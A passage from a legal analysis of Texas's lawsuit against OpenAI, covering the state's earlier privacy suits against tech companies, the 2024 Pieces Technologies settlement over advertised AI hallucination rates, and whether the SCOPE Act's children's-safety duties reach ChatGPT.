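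Google's reasons for settling are not public. Judging from the timing, it may have settled because it could still lose in the Supreme Court and because the jurisdiction ruling had not ended the biometric suit, where each violation could cost $25,000. Texas got more than a billion dollars from two cases in which it had lost the most recent rulings, so the size of the settlement is poor evidence that its legal arguments were sound.

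The jurisdiction ruling also exposed a weakness in deception claims. If a company scans the face of someone in Dallas, the state can say that the scan happened in Texas. But a company usually writes its privacy statement at its headquarters and publishes the same text worldwide, so it can more easily argue that it did nothing in Texas in particular. This contrast is an inference from the two kinds of claim, not part of the court's ruling.

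### Driver data

In August 2024, Texas sued General Motors under the DTPA, alleging that the company had recorded how its customers drove and sold the data to firms that used it to produce driver scores for insurers. Texas also alleged that GM had not clearly warned customers about this. GM said it was reviewing the complaint and shared the state's wish to protect consumers' privacy.

In January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity. According to the state, Arity paid phone app makers to include its tracking software, which collected users' locations and movements without their knowledge. Allstate allegedly used the data to set insurance prices and sold it to other insurers. Allstate replied that Arity collects data only after consumers consent, and that it complies with the law.

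The General Motors case is about deceptive sales practices, whereas Texas sued Allstate and Arity under the TDPSA and other statutes. It was the state's first suit under the TDPSA. The Act covers personal data in general, so Texas could use it for phone locations, which are not on CUBI's list of biometric identifiers.

Bloomberg Law listed the claims against General Motors and Allstate as pending in May 2025. Their status since then is unclear. Neither case appears in the surveys of Paxton's technology cases that Crowell & Moring and The Texas Tribune published in May 2026.

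### Netflix and WhatsApp

In May 2026 Paxton filed two more cases about data within ten days of each other, both under the DTPA.

Texas sued Netflix on 11 May, accusing the company of collecting data about children and other viewers without consent. According to Mealey's *Texas Sues Netflix, Alleging Data Sharing Consumer Protection Law Violations* (2026), the petition alleges that Netflix passed users' data to commercial data brokers and advertising technology companies while saying it did not share the data. Texas also says Netflix designed its service to addict users.

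Netflix has asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Its lawyers argued that a state court in McKinney, a suburb of Dallas, could not rule on decisions executives made about 1,700 miles away, according to the media newsletter Next TMT. No ruling on the request has surfaced. Texas filed the OpenAI suit in the same county, Collin, and OpenAI also has its headquarters in California, so its lawyers could reuse much of the argument, although one trial judge's decision would not bind another.

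On 21 May Texas sued Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp. WhatsApp tells users that their messages are private, but Texas alleges that the two companies "have access to virtually all" of them. The state is asking a court to bar the companies from reading any Texan's messages without consent. Meta has long said that it cannot read WhatsApp messages because the service encrypts them so that only the sender and recipient can. No ruling in the case has been reported.

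The WhatsApp suit depends on a disputed technical fact, whether Meta has access to users' messages. The claim fails if Meta can show that it has none, but its privacy statements will be very hard to defend if Texas can prove otherwise. In the facial-recognition suit, everyone agreed that Facebook had scanned faces, and the argument was over notice and consent.

None of the suits that Crowell & Moring lists from October 2024 to May 2026 relies on CUBI. When the office set up its privacy team in 2024, ACC expected it to look for more CUBI cases. The office seems to have found deception claims more useful.

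### From data collectors to chatbots

A claim that a company took data requires a law that protects the data and a person who did not agree to hand it over. Both requirements are difficult to meet in a case about a chatbot. People who type questions into ChatGPT know that they are sending them to ChatGPT. Texas would have to argue that they had not agreed to some later use of their messages, such as training a new model. That argument is reasonable, but it is harder to explain to a jury than a claim that a company scanned the faces of people who had never signed up.

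The nearest equivalent to those people would be someone whose friend, doctor or employer describes them to a chatbot. That person has not consented, and the description may reveal far more than a photograph. But CUBI protects body measurements, so it does not cover written facts about a person's health or marriage.

For a claim of misdescription, Texas needs a public statement and a practice that contradicts it, and the type of data hardly matters. According to Bracewell and Syed, under the state's reading of the Act, it can compare anything a technology company publishes with what the company does. They warn that old, obscure or subjective statements can all lead to a claim.

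If a chatbot company told users that it erased conversations on request but kept copies, the case would look much like the Incognito claim against Google, with a "delete" button in place of a private browsing mode. It would not matter that users had typed everything voluntarily. The office was already investigating something similar in August 2025, when it compared chatbots' promises of confidentiality with the companies' terms of service.

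The office also focused on deception in its investigation of Meta's AI glasses, which Paxton announced on 20 May 2026. The glasses can record sound and video through a small camera in the frame. The civil investigative demand, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, concerns whether Meta "deceptively misrepresents the extent of its use of private data". The office contrasted Meta's description of the glasses as "designed for privacy" with an allegation that a subcontractor in Kenya can see users' private information. It could easily have focused instead on the taking of data without consent, since the glasses will record many people who have not agreed to it.

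Privacy statements are also useful in these cases because investigators can check company records to see whether a company kept a conversation or sold location data. A promise that a chatbot is safe is much less exact, so the method that worked in the case over Google's settings will not work for every claim against OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI faces no count under CUBI or the TDPSA

Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists no count under CUBI or the TDPSA. In a passage of the petition that Smalley quotes, Texas does accuse OpenAI of exploiting users by "leveraging their data and safety" to raise its market value. It also alleges under the SCOPE Act that OpenAI fails to give parents tools to limit the sharing or sale of a child's personal information.

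Texas has not explained the omission, so any reason is an inference. There are several candidates, and they are not equally convincing.

For CUBI, the simplest explanation is that the law does not apply to most ChatGPT conversations, which are text and contain no biometric identifier. People also speak to ChatGPT and upload photographs, so a claim over voiceprints or face geometry is conceivable, but Texas would have to show that OpenAI extracted them from the recordings or images.

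An exemption has made this harder since 1 January 2026. The Legislature amended CUBI in the same bill that created TRAIGA, the state's AI law. CUBI no longer applies to biometric identifiers that a company processes or stores in developing or offering an AI system, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific individual. CUBI would probably still cover Facebook's photo tags, because the feature was designed to identify specific people. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so OpenAI would have a strong claim to the exemption. The state might still be able to challenge conduct before 2026, depending on whether a court applied the exemption retroactively.

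The petition does not include a CUBI count, which at $25,000 per violation would have been worth more to the state than any of the other claims. Money therefore cannot explain the omission.

The usual suspect for the TDPSA is its notice-and-cure period. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154*, the attorney general must write to a company at least 30 days before suing and identify the specific provisions it has allegedly violated. Texas cannot sue if, within those 30 days, the company fixes the violation and sends a written statement that it has:

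- cured the violation
- told the affected consumer, if the office has passed on that person's contact details
- supplied documents showing how it cured the violation
- changed its internal policies, if necessary, to prevent another one

A company that fixes a violation of the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) in time after receiving notice pays no penalty, however long the violation lasted. If it later breaks its written promise, it owes up to $7,500 per violation. To include a TDPSA claim on 23 October, Texas would have had to notify OpenAI in writing by 23 September, and OpenAI could then have removed the claim by complying. A company cannot block a suit under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) by changing its behaviour.

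So the cure period makes the TDPSA unattractive to an office that wants a large penalty, but it is weak as a complete explanation. Texas still sent DeepSeek a notice in 2025 and sued Allstate. The office had also been publicly concerned about OpenAI since at least August 2026, when it joined the multistate letter about possible violations of data privacy laws, so it had time to send a notice.

A better explanation may be that the TDPSA would add little. A notice under that law has to name specific provisions, and the reported allegations about OpenAI's use of data are mostly general. If Texas finds a false statement about data, it can use the DTPA, which has a maximum penalty of $10,000, compared with $7,500 under the TDPSA. The attorney general's office may also be repeating its approach from February 2026, when it sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in Collin County and cited the same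 two statutes as in the OpenAI suit.

Texas could try to fill this gap by amending the OpenAI petition, as Paxton did when he added the Incognito claim to the first Google suit months after filing it. If discovery showed that OpenAI used conversations in ways it had not disclosed, Texas could add specific allegations to its DTPA count immediately. Before adding a TDPSA count, it would have to give OpenAI 30 days to fix the alleged violation.

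## The 2024 settlement over an AI company's accuracy claims

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' records. On 18 September 2024 Paxton announced that the company had settled allegations that it overstated the tool's accuracy. The case concerned how often a product was wrong, unlike the cases against Meta and Google. Texas now makes the same complaint, less precisely, about ChatGPT.

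### The tool and its errors

According to D Magazine, the software condensed up to 6,000 pages of a patient's records, including doctors' notes and laboratory results, into about 150 words and updated the text every two minutes. Doctors and nurses at Houston Methodist, a large hospital system, began using it in January 2023, partly to brief whoever was taking over a patient's care.

A generative AI model sometimes produces a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. In a hospital summary, this could be a symptom the patient never had or a drug that nobody prescribed. The false statement reads just like the true ones around it, so a doctor can catch it only by knowing the patient or checking the record, which the summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

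The settlement defines a hallucination more broadly, as a generative AI product "creating an output that is incorrect or misleading", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A summary that leaves out a serious allergy is misleading even if every sentence in it is true, so whether an omission counts as a hallucination depends on which definition a company uses.

### The advertised rates

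Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. The two rates are equal, and a buyer could not tell from them how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one.

In August 2023, the company announced that its software had written more than a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 (Pieces Technologies, 2023). That is 100 times the rate it later advertised. The announcement's headline gave the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign, which is correct for 0.1%, but a hospital administrator could easily have confused it with the later "<.001%".

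The lower figure may reflect a real improvement. Ruben Amarasingham, the chief executive of Pieces, said in 2023 that the error rate was "improving rapidly" and that the company was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries. Pieces also said it guaranteed its rate by contract, so it had some reason not to publish a number it expected to miss.

D Magazine left out the word "severe" and reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors, which turned a claim about severe errors into a claim about all errors.

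### What one in 100,000 means

A hospital generating 100,000 summaries could expect fewer than one severe hallucination at the advertised rate and up to 100 at the 2023 rate. By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At that volume, the two rates allow about 54 and 5,400 severe hallucinations, respectively. These figures assume that Pieces counted errors per summary, as Amarasingham did in 2023. Counting per sentence would make the rate look several times lower.

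None of these figures includes the errors that Pieces did not consider severe. There are good reasons to separate severe errors from the rest. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation that wrongly says the patient was vomiting. That could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. But somebody has to decide which errors count as severe, and that decision can change the figures enormously.

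Suppose the software drafts 100,000 summaries, and 1,000 of them contain one false statement each. These numbers are invented, but they show how the advertised rate could vary:

| What the company counts | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every false statement in the drafts | 1,000 | 1% |
| Only those that could affect diagnosis or treatment | 500 | 0.5% |
| Only those among the 500 that remain after reviewers correct the drafts | 50 | 0.05% |
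| Only those among the 50 that a reviewer expects to cause grave injury | 0 | Below 0.001% |

The software is equally good in every row. A company could honestly report any of these rates, but a hospital that mistook the last rate for the first would be badly misled.

The second row is realistic. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 10 of the 19 hallucinations were major, meaning they affected diagnosis or management. Counting only major errors would have roughly halved the hallucination rate.

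The third row depends on who checks the summaries. According to D Magazine, Pieces used a second layer of AI to flag questionable summaries for review by the company's own board-certified physicians. The patient's doctor could also read and edit a summary before using it. If the second AI failed to flag an error, the patient's doctor might correct it without telling anyone, or might not notice it. In either case, a company that counted only the errors its own reviewers found would miss it.

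Independent reviewers might also disagree with each other. *CARE* (2026) tests a system for catching errors in AI-written medical summaries. On short notes of medical visits, the system's measured failure rate for omissions was 6.7% when one clinician decided which omissions mattered and 21.0% when another did. The sample was only 15 or 16 documents, so the exact percentages mean little, but a threefold gap between two clinicians makes it hard to justify advertising a rate to three decimal places.

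Proving that severe errors are very rare also takes a lot of reviewing. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At a minute each, which is optimistic for a summary of thousands of pages, this would take 5,000 hours.

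Texas needed to show only that the Pieces tool was less accurate than the company claimed, not that it was bad. A tool can fall short of such a claim and still be worth using. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used an AI system to write summaries of patients' stays, and the researchers found a low potential for harm, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

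### What Texas alleged and what Pieces signed

The Texas attorney general's office said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. Its investigation found that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals, according to its 2024 press release on the settlement. The office did not publish its own error rate in the announcement or identify any false summary or any patient who had been harmed.

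The case ended in an assurance of voluntary compliance under the DTPA. The two sides asked a district court to approve it in late August 2024, about three weeks before Paxton announced it, according to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. Law firms that summarised the document describe these terms:

- **Metrics.** If Pieces advertises a figure for the accuracy of its AI, it must clearly disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it.
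- **Auditor.** Instead of making that disclosure, Pieces can hire an independent auditor whose findings support its claims.
- **Marketing claims.** Pieces may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products, including their accuracy and how it tests and monitors them. It also may not hide financial arrangements with people who endorse them.
- **Warnings.** Pieces must tell current and future customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses and misuses. This includes the type of data or models it used in training, the product's limitations, and the risks to patients and staff.
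- **Monitoring.** Pieces must answer the attorney general's written questions about compliance within 30 days.
- **Duration.** The obligations last five years, into 2029. Pieces says the office can rescind them on request after one year.
- **Money.** Pieces paid nothing.

Summaries of the settlement differ on whether it requires an auditor. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) makes one sound compulsory, but WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) and Kelley Drye both describe hiring one as an alternative to disclosure. If it is an alternative, a company that hired an auditor might be able to keep its counting method private. Texas now also wants an independent evaluator for OpenAI's models.

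These terms set no minimum level of accuracy. Pieces could still advertise a rate that covered only the most serious errors, as long as the rate was true and the company clearly explained what it covered. The settlement addresses the problem in the table above by requiring the company to disclose which row its rate is based on.

The office has not explained why it accepted no money. One possible reason is that the maximum penalty might have been small. If a court had counted one violation for each of four hospitals, it could have awarded at most $40,000. Counting each summary as a violation would have produced an absurd total in the billions, and the office would have had to defend that method against a fairly small local company.

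The assurance still has some legal force. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, if Pieces later breaks its terms, the breach is prima facie evidence of a DTPA violation, which means it is enough to prove one unless the company rebuts it. The state would then have to prove only the breach, which is easier than proving how often an AI model hallucinates. The section also allows the attorney general's office to reopen a closed matter at any time. Rangel reports that the state released its claims over the metrics, so it is unclear how much of the original dispute it could revive.

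### The company's reply

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). Its main objections were that:

- the assurance makes no mention of the safety of its products, and there is no evidence that the public interest was ever at risk
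- the assurance is solely about how the company reported hallucination rates, using a classification of errors by severity
- no industry-wide classification exists for hallucinations in hospital summaries, and Pieces had spent several years developing one
- it had paid no financial penalty, and had signed to show "leadership, transparency, and collaboration"

Pieces has a point about the press release. It says the office's investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", but no court made such a finding, and the assurance, as quoted by Kelley Drye, states only that the claims "may have violated the DTPA".

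The objection about safety is weaker. According to WilmerHale's summary, the terms include a duty to disclose risks to patients, such as physical injury from an inaccurate output, although the allegations may have been confined to error rates. Accuracy is also hard to separate from safety in a product that doctors use to decide on treatment.

The lack of an industry standard supports arguments on both sides. Pieces could hardly have violated a standard that did not exist, and it deserves some credit for trying to create one. But because "severe" had no shared meaning, a hospital could not tell what Pieces was promising unless the company explained how it used the word.

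### How far the case resembles the one against OpenAI

Pieces is the closest earlier case to Texas's allegation that OpenAI made false claims about ChatGPT's reliability. In both, the state used the DTPA to challenge what a company said about the quality of a generative AI model's output. The allegedly false statements in the WhatsApp and Google cases were instead about what the companies did with people's data. A claim about accuracy is a prediction about how a model will behave, because a company cannot decide whether its model will get a particular answer right in the way it decides whether to keep a search history.

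The Pieces case also showed that the office would bring such a claim without a law written for AI. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* calls it the first settlement by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software. It concludes that states do not need new legislation to regulate AI, which is true at least of false advertising.

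The resemblance is weaker on proof. Pieces gave a number, and reviewers could in principle have checked it by comparing enough summaries with the patients' records. If a company only calls its chatbot reliable, no particular error rate would make the statement false. ChatGPT also answers questions on almost any subject, so its error rate depends heavily on which questions a tester chooses. Texas would be better off with a specific statement by OpenAI that it could compare with test results, such as a claimed score or a promise about medical answers.

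Pieces made its claims to hospitals, whose staff can ask for test data and negotiate a contract. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* highlights this use of a consumer law in a sale between businesses. OpenAI, by contrast, addresses the general public, including teenagers. Its users usually have no patient record to check an answer against and may not know when to doubt one, which makes the OpenAI case a more natural use of a consumer law. A jury might also more readily believe that a vague assurance misled an ordinary user than that it misled a hospital.

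The settlement sets no precedent on any of these points. Pieces agreed to terms before Texas had to prove anything, and a judge who approves an assurance does not decide whether the company deceived its customers. OpenAI can argue that the state misreads the DTPA, and it has far more money than Pieces to spend on litigation. It can also contest jurisdiction, which would have been hopeless for Pieces because it is based in Dallas.

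## The children's online safety law and whether it covers ChatGPT

The second count of the OpenAI petition falls under the SCOPE Act, which requires certain online services to ask for users' ages, give parents control over their children's accounts and limit their use of children's data. A company can break these rules without misleading anyone, so this count does not depend on anything OpenAI advertised. But most of the Act applies only to services where users meet and post things for each other to see, and people use ChatGPT mainly to talk to a machine. OpenAI could therefore win on this count even if its protections for children are poor.

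### Which companies and which children

The Act, House Bill 18 of 2023, took effect on 1 September 2024 as chapter 509 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. Its basic definitions are so broad that most companies with a website would qualify. A digital service is any website, application, program or software that collects or processes personal identifying information and connects to the internet. A digital service provider is a person who owns or operates one and decides why and how to collect and process users' information.

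Section 509.002 then excludes the majority of them. Apart from one duty about pornography and similar material, the Act applies only to a provider whose service does all of the following:

- connects users in a way that lets them socially interact with other users on the service
- lets a user create "a public or semi-public profile" for signing into and using the service
- lets a user create or post content that other users can view, for example on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed

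A service that passes this test may still be exempt. The law exempts banks, small businesses, universities, and services that offer only email or direct messaging, among others. It also exempts services that mainly provide news, sports, commerce or content "primarily generated or selected" by the provider, as long as any chat or comment features are incidental. This would exempt a newspaper's website with a comments section, and it might exempt ChatGPT.

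The Act defines a minor as anyone under 18 whom a court has not given the legal standing of an adult. Most of its duties concern only known minors, whom the provider knows to be under 18. The Act treats a provider as knowing this if the child registers an age under 18, or if a parent reports the child's age or successfully disputes the age on the account. A 15-year-old who registers as 21 is therefore not a known minor unless a parent corrects the age or the provider finds out some other way.

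### What the Act requires

Four sections matter most for the OpenAI case:

- Section 509.051 forbids a provider to let anyone create an account without registering an age. A user cannot change that age later without a "commercially reasonable review process". Nothing in the section requires the provider to check that the age is true.
- Section 509.052 limits what a provider may do with a known minor's data. It may collect only what it reasonably needs to provide the service, and may use the data only for the purpose for which it collected them. It may not share or sell the data, collect the child's precise location, show the child targeted advertising or let the child buy anything. A verified parent can relax these rules.
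- Section 509.054 requires parental tools. A verified parent must be able to control the child's privacy and account settings, change the limits in section 509.052, and monitor and limit the time the child spends on the service.
- Section 509.101 requires the provider to verify the identity of anyone who wants to act as a child's parent, and that person's relationship to the child, by a commercially reasonable method.

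Parents can also ask to download or delete the information a provider holds about their child.

The Act relies on the DTPA for its penalties. Section 509.151 makes any violation a deceptive act under the DTPA, so the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation without proving that the company deceived anyone. Only the attorney general's Consumer Protection Division can bring these claims. A parent can ask a court to declare that a company has broken the Act or to order it to comply, but cannot bring a class action.

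This arrangement helps Texas with the free version of ChatGPT, because the SCOPE Act's definition of a digital service does not mention payment. TikTok's objection that the DTPA does not cover free apps is therefore weaker here. Texas would still face the usual uncertainty over how to count violations, since the Act does not say what counts as one. If a court counted one violation for each known minor whose parent OpenAI failed to verify, 10,000 such minors would expose the company to penalties of up to $100 million.

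### The first case, against TikTok

Texas first used the Act on 3 October 2024, about a month after it took effect. The state alleged that TikTok had failed to verify parents and guardians, among other violations, according to Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act*. It also accused TikTok of sharing and selling minors' personal information. Texas asked for $10,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring. TikTok denied the accusations within hours, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton sues TikTok for violating new Texas social media law* (2024).

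One of TikTok's defences is that the Act did not give it fair notice of what it had to do. Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a state may not punish a company for breaking a rule too vague to follow. TikTok has some support for this argument, because the Act does not define what makes a method of verifying parents commercially reasonable. A company could ask for a credit card, a driving licence or the child's birth certificate. These vary greatly in cost and intrusiveness, and the first two do not show that the adult is the child's parent. But a company that made no attempt to check would have trouble relying on this defence.

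A Texas trial court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and in January 2026 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals declined to intervene before trial. Neither decision settled whether TikTok had broken the Act. Texas won a ruling against TikTok in September 2026, but that ruling was on the state's DTPA claims.

OpenAI could make a stronger fair-notice argument than TikTok. TikTok clearly ran a service where people have profiles and post videos for each other, so it was uncertain only about how to comply. OpenAI can argue that the Act gave no notice that it covered AI assistants at all. Texas could reply that its attorney general's office announced in December 2024 that it would apply the Act to AI products, but the office's press release cannot extend the statute.

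In February 2026, Texas brought similar claims against Snap. The petition from the Texas Attorney General's Office, *State of Texas v. Snap Inc* (2026), cites sections 509.052, 509.054 and 509.101, as the TikTok petition had. In May 2026, Texas sued Discord, partly to require age verification under the Act. Snapchat, TikTok and Discord are all social networks, so the state had little trouble arguing that their users interact with each other, and the cases offer little guidance on ChatGPT.

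### What federal courts have blocked

Texas had a practical reason to sue TikTok under those three sections, since a federal court had already blocked the Act's most ambitious requirement. The same court later blocked several others.

Two groups of opponents had sued Paxton in the summer of 2024. The first was two trade associations whose members include Google and Meta, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice. The second was a student group called Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (SEAT), a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. The district court granted part of the first group's request on 30 August 2024 and part of the second group's on 7 February 2025.

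| Provision | Requirement | Order that blocked it | District court's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509.053 | Keep known minors from seeing sexual material and content that promotes such things as suicide, self-harm or drug abuse | Both | Free speech, vagueness and, in the first order, conflict with federal law |
| 509.052(2)(D) | Show known minors no targeted advertising | February 2025 | Free speech |
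| 509.055 | Make a reasonable effort to stop advertisers offering known minors things they cannot legally use or do | February 2025 | Free speech and vagueness |
| 509.057 | Check that users are adults if over a third of the material is obscene or sexually harmful to minors | February 2025 | Free speech |

The court applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. In the August 2024 order, it found that the filtering duty in section 509.053 restricted too much speech in some respects and left out too much harmful material in others. It also blocked a related duty in section 509.056 to keep recommendation algorithms from undermining the filtering.

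In August 2024 the court refused to block the Act in its entirety and found that its definition of covered companies was not unconstitutionally vague. That finding could hurt OpenAI's fair-notice argument, although the challenge came from trade associations for social media companies and the court was not considering chatbots. In February 2025 the court refused to block the age registration requirement because opponents had not shown that registering an age would by itself prohibit any speech.

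### The appeal

Paxton appealed both orders to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel ruled on 24 July 2026. The majority opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026) kept the block on filtering but would have lifted the February 2025 order.

The panel decided the filtering question entirely under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that says no online service may be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Texas argued that the SCOPE Act punishes a company for failing to follow required procedures, whether or not a post harms anyone. Douglas answered that those procedures consist of monitoring and removing other people's posts, which is a publisher's work. She added that if Texas were right, any state could get around Section 230 by rewriting an ordinary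 injury claim as a statutory duty.

SEAT and the other plaintiffs in the second case lost instead because they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The Act regulates platforms, not the people who use them, so these plaintiffs had to show that a platform would probably respond by blocking particular speech. The panel found their fears too speculative. On section 509.057, the panel followed a 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding a similar Texas law on age checks for pornographic websites.

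Judge James Ho would have lifted both orders. He argued that a platform's choice of which posts to show is the platform's own speech, so Section 230 does not protect it. He also argued that a platform could comply with the Act even if a harmful post got through, just as a parent is not necessarily negligent when a child misbehaves.

Texas took up this argument in August, when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). CCIA and NetChoice urged the court to leave the panel's decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Court Should Reject Texas Push To Revive 'Harmful' Content Law* (2026). But on 28 October 2026, five days after Texas sued OpenAI, the Fifth Circuit's order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) granted a rehearing before all the court's eligible judges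 and vacated the panel's opinion. The court has not yet set a date for argument.

The panel's ruling no longer has effect, so both of the district court's original orders apparently remain in force. They include the order against section 509.057, even though the plaintiffs accept that the Supreme Court's decision defeats their challenge to that section. Texas can still enforce the rules on registering ages, verifying parents, providing parental tools, giving parents access to data and limiting the use of children's data, except for the limits on targeted advertising.

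The blocked filtering duty comes closest to the worst allegations against OpenAI. Texas alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm and gave a teenager fatal advice about drugs, and section 509.053 lists both self-harm and substance abuse. But the SCOPE Act allegations that Bot Mutiny describes concern ages, parents and data. Texas brings its claims about dangerous conversations under the DTPA, where it must connect them to a deception or a failure to warn.

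If the full Fifth Circuit revives the filtering duty, Texas could try to add it to the petition. Section 230 would probably be a weaker defence for OpenAI than for a social network, because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model rather than from another user. The free-speech and vagueness objections would remain, since the panel did not rule on them. Texas would also have to show that the Act covers ChatGPT.

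### Testing ChatGPT against the definition

OpenAI easily meets the basic definition of a digital service provider because it operates ChatGPT, which collects personal information over the internet, and decides how and why to collect that information. Altman fits the definition less clearly. The Act would apply to him only if he personally owned or operated the service and determined the purpose and means of handling users' data. Running the company that does these things might not be enough.

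The harder question is whether ChatGPT is social in the way the Act requires. An ordinary conversation involves one person and a program, and a program is not another user in the normal sense. The petition cites a Common Sense Media report that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. This may help explain why Texas is worried, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT meets the definition, because those teenagers are interacting with the chatbot rather than with other users.

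Texas therefore needs to rely on features that involve other people. The table compares the main ones with the wording of the Act.

| ChatGPT feature | Users interact with each other? | Public or semi-public profile? | Others can see users' content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | No | No, only a private account | No |
| Conversation shared by a link | Barely, if others can only read it | Doubtful | Yes |
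| Custom chatbot published for others | Barely, since people use the chatbot without meeting its creator | Possibly, if the creator's name is visible | Probably |
| Group chat with ChatGPT | Yes | Possibly, if members see each other's names and pictures | Yes, much as in a chat room |

Group chats, which OpenAI introduced in late 2025, give the state its best chance of showing that the Act covers ChatGPT. But the Act does not define a "semi-public" profile, and a court could decide that a name visible to a few invited friends is private. The profile must also be for "signing into and using" the service, and a person can use most of ChatGPT without joining a group. Even if Texas succeeds on this point, group chats would not support a claim about the period before they existed.

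The Act's test is what a service "allows" users to do, which gives Texas a good answer to the objection that hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to meet people. The Legislature also exempted certain services whose interactive features are incidental, which would have been unnecessary if incidental features could never bring a service under the Act. On this reading, a service with a minor social feature is covered unless it belongs to one of the exempt types.

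But ChatGPT may well belong to an exempt category. It mainly gives users text and images that OpenAI's model produces, which sounds very much like content "primarily generated" by the provider, and the group chats seem incidental to that. If a court agrees, ChatGPT is exempt even if it meets all three parts of the social test.

With this defence, OpenAI would be telling a court that ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's own content, and families suing over a death or injury could quote that against the company. The admission would also weaken any attempt to use Section 230, which protects companies from liability for content that other people provide. OpenAI's lawyers could make the argument as an alternative to their other defences, but they might prefer to rely on the missing profile instead.

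Texas, for its part, cannot easily deny that OpenAI generates ChatGPT's content, because much of its case assumes that OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT tells people. It would do better to argue that the Legislature meant the exemption for publishers and shops, which show every visitor much the same content, and not for a program that writes a new reply to each user. That is plausibly what legislators intended in 2023, but the exemption contains no such limit.

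Texas could also argue that the Act covers ChatGPT because OpenAI offered Sora, a video app launched in 2025. Sora had user profiles and a feed of other people's videos, so it would have met the social test much more easily than ChatGPT. Read literally, section 509.002 applies the Act to a *provider* who offers a qualifying service. On that reading, Sora would have made OpenAI a covered provider, with duties for everything it offers, including ChatGPT.

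That reading would have the strange result that Google owes the Act's duties on every one of its products because it owns YouTube. The exemptions for messaging and for provider-generated content also refer to providing a particular digital service, which suggests that the Legislature expected courts to look at services one at a time. A court would probably do so here.

OpenAI can also use the state's own description of the law. In its August 2026 request to the Fifth Circuit, Texas said that the Act "regulates social-media companies' own speech and expressive products", according to MLex. Two months later, Texas applied the Act to OpenAI, which is best known for a chatbot. The description does not bind Texas, because the state was responding to a challenge by social media companies. But Douglas, the judge who ruled against Texas, also described the law as regulating social media websites.

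OpenAI has the better argument on the Act's wording alone, mostly because of the exemption for provider-generated content. Texas could more easily have argued that the Act covers Character.AI, where users create characters for other users to talk to. There is no known ruling on whether the Act covers a chatbot, so the Collin County court may be the first to decide.

Section 509.057, the one duty that does not depend on the social test, is unlikely to help the state. It applies to any digital service provider that knowingly publishes or distributes material of which more than a third is obscene or sexually harmful to minors. Texas would have to show that this describes ChatGPT, which people also use for homework and office work. A federal order also currently stops Paxton from enforcing the section.

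### OpenAI's age checks and parental controls

If the Act does apply, the next question is what OpenAI failed to do. The petition and the company describe its protections very differently.

The petition, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, says ChatGPT's free version has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". It says the paid version asks users their age but has no way to verify it. It also alleges that OpenAI never asks for or checks information about who a child's parent is, and does not give verified parents the tools the Act requires.

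OpenAI had answered similar accusations when Florida sued it in June 2026. It told ABC 17 News that it had built a more protective version of its products for minors and a tool that predicts a user's age. It said that it uses the protective version by default when it is not confident of someone's age, and that it gives parents tools to monitor how their children use AI. Florida disputed OpenAI's account of its parental controls in court. *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) opens with the words "Not so", with a footnote citing the company's page for parents.

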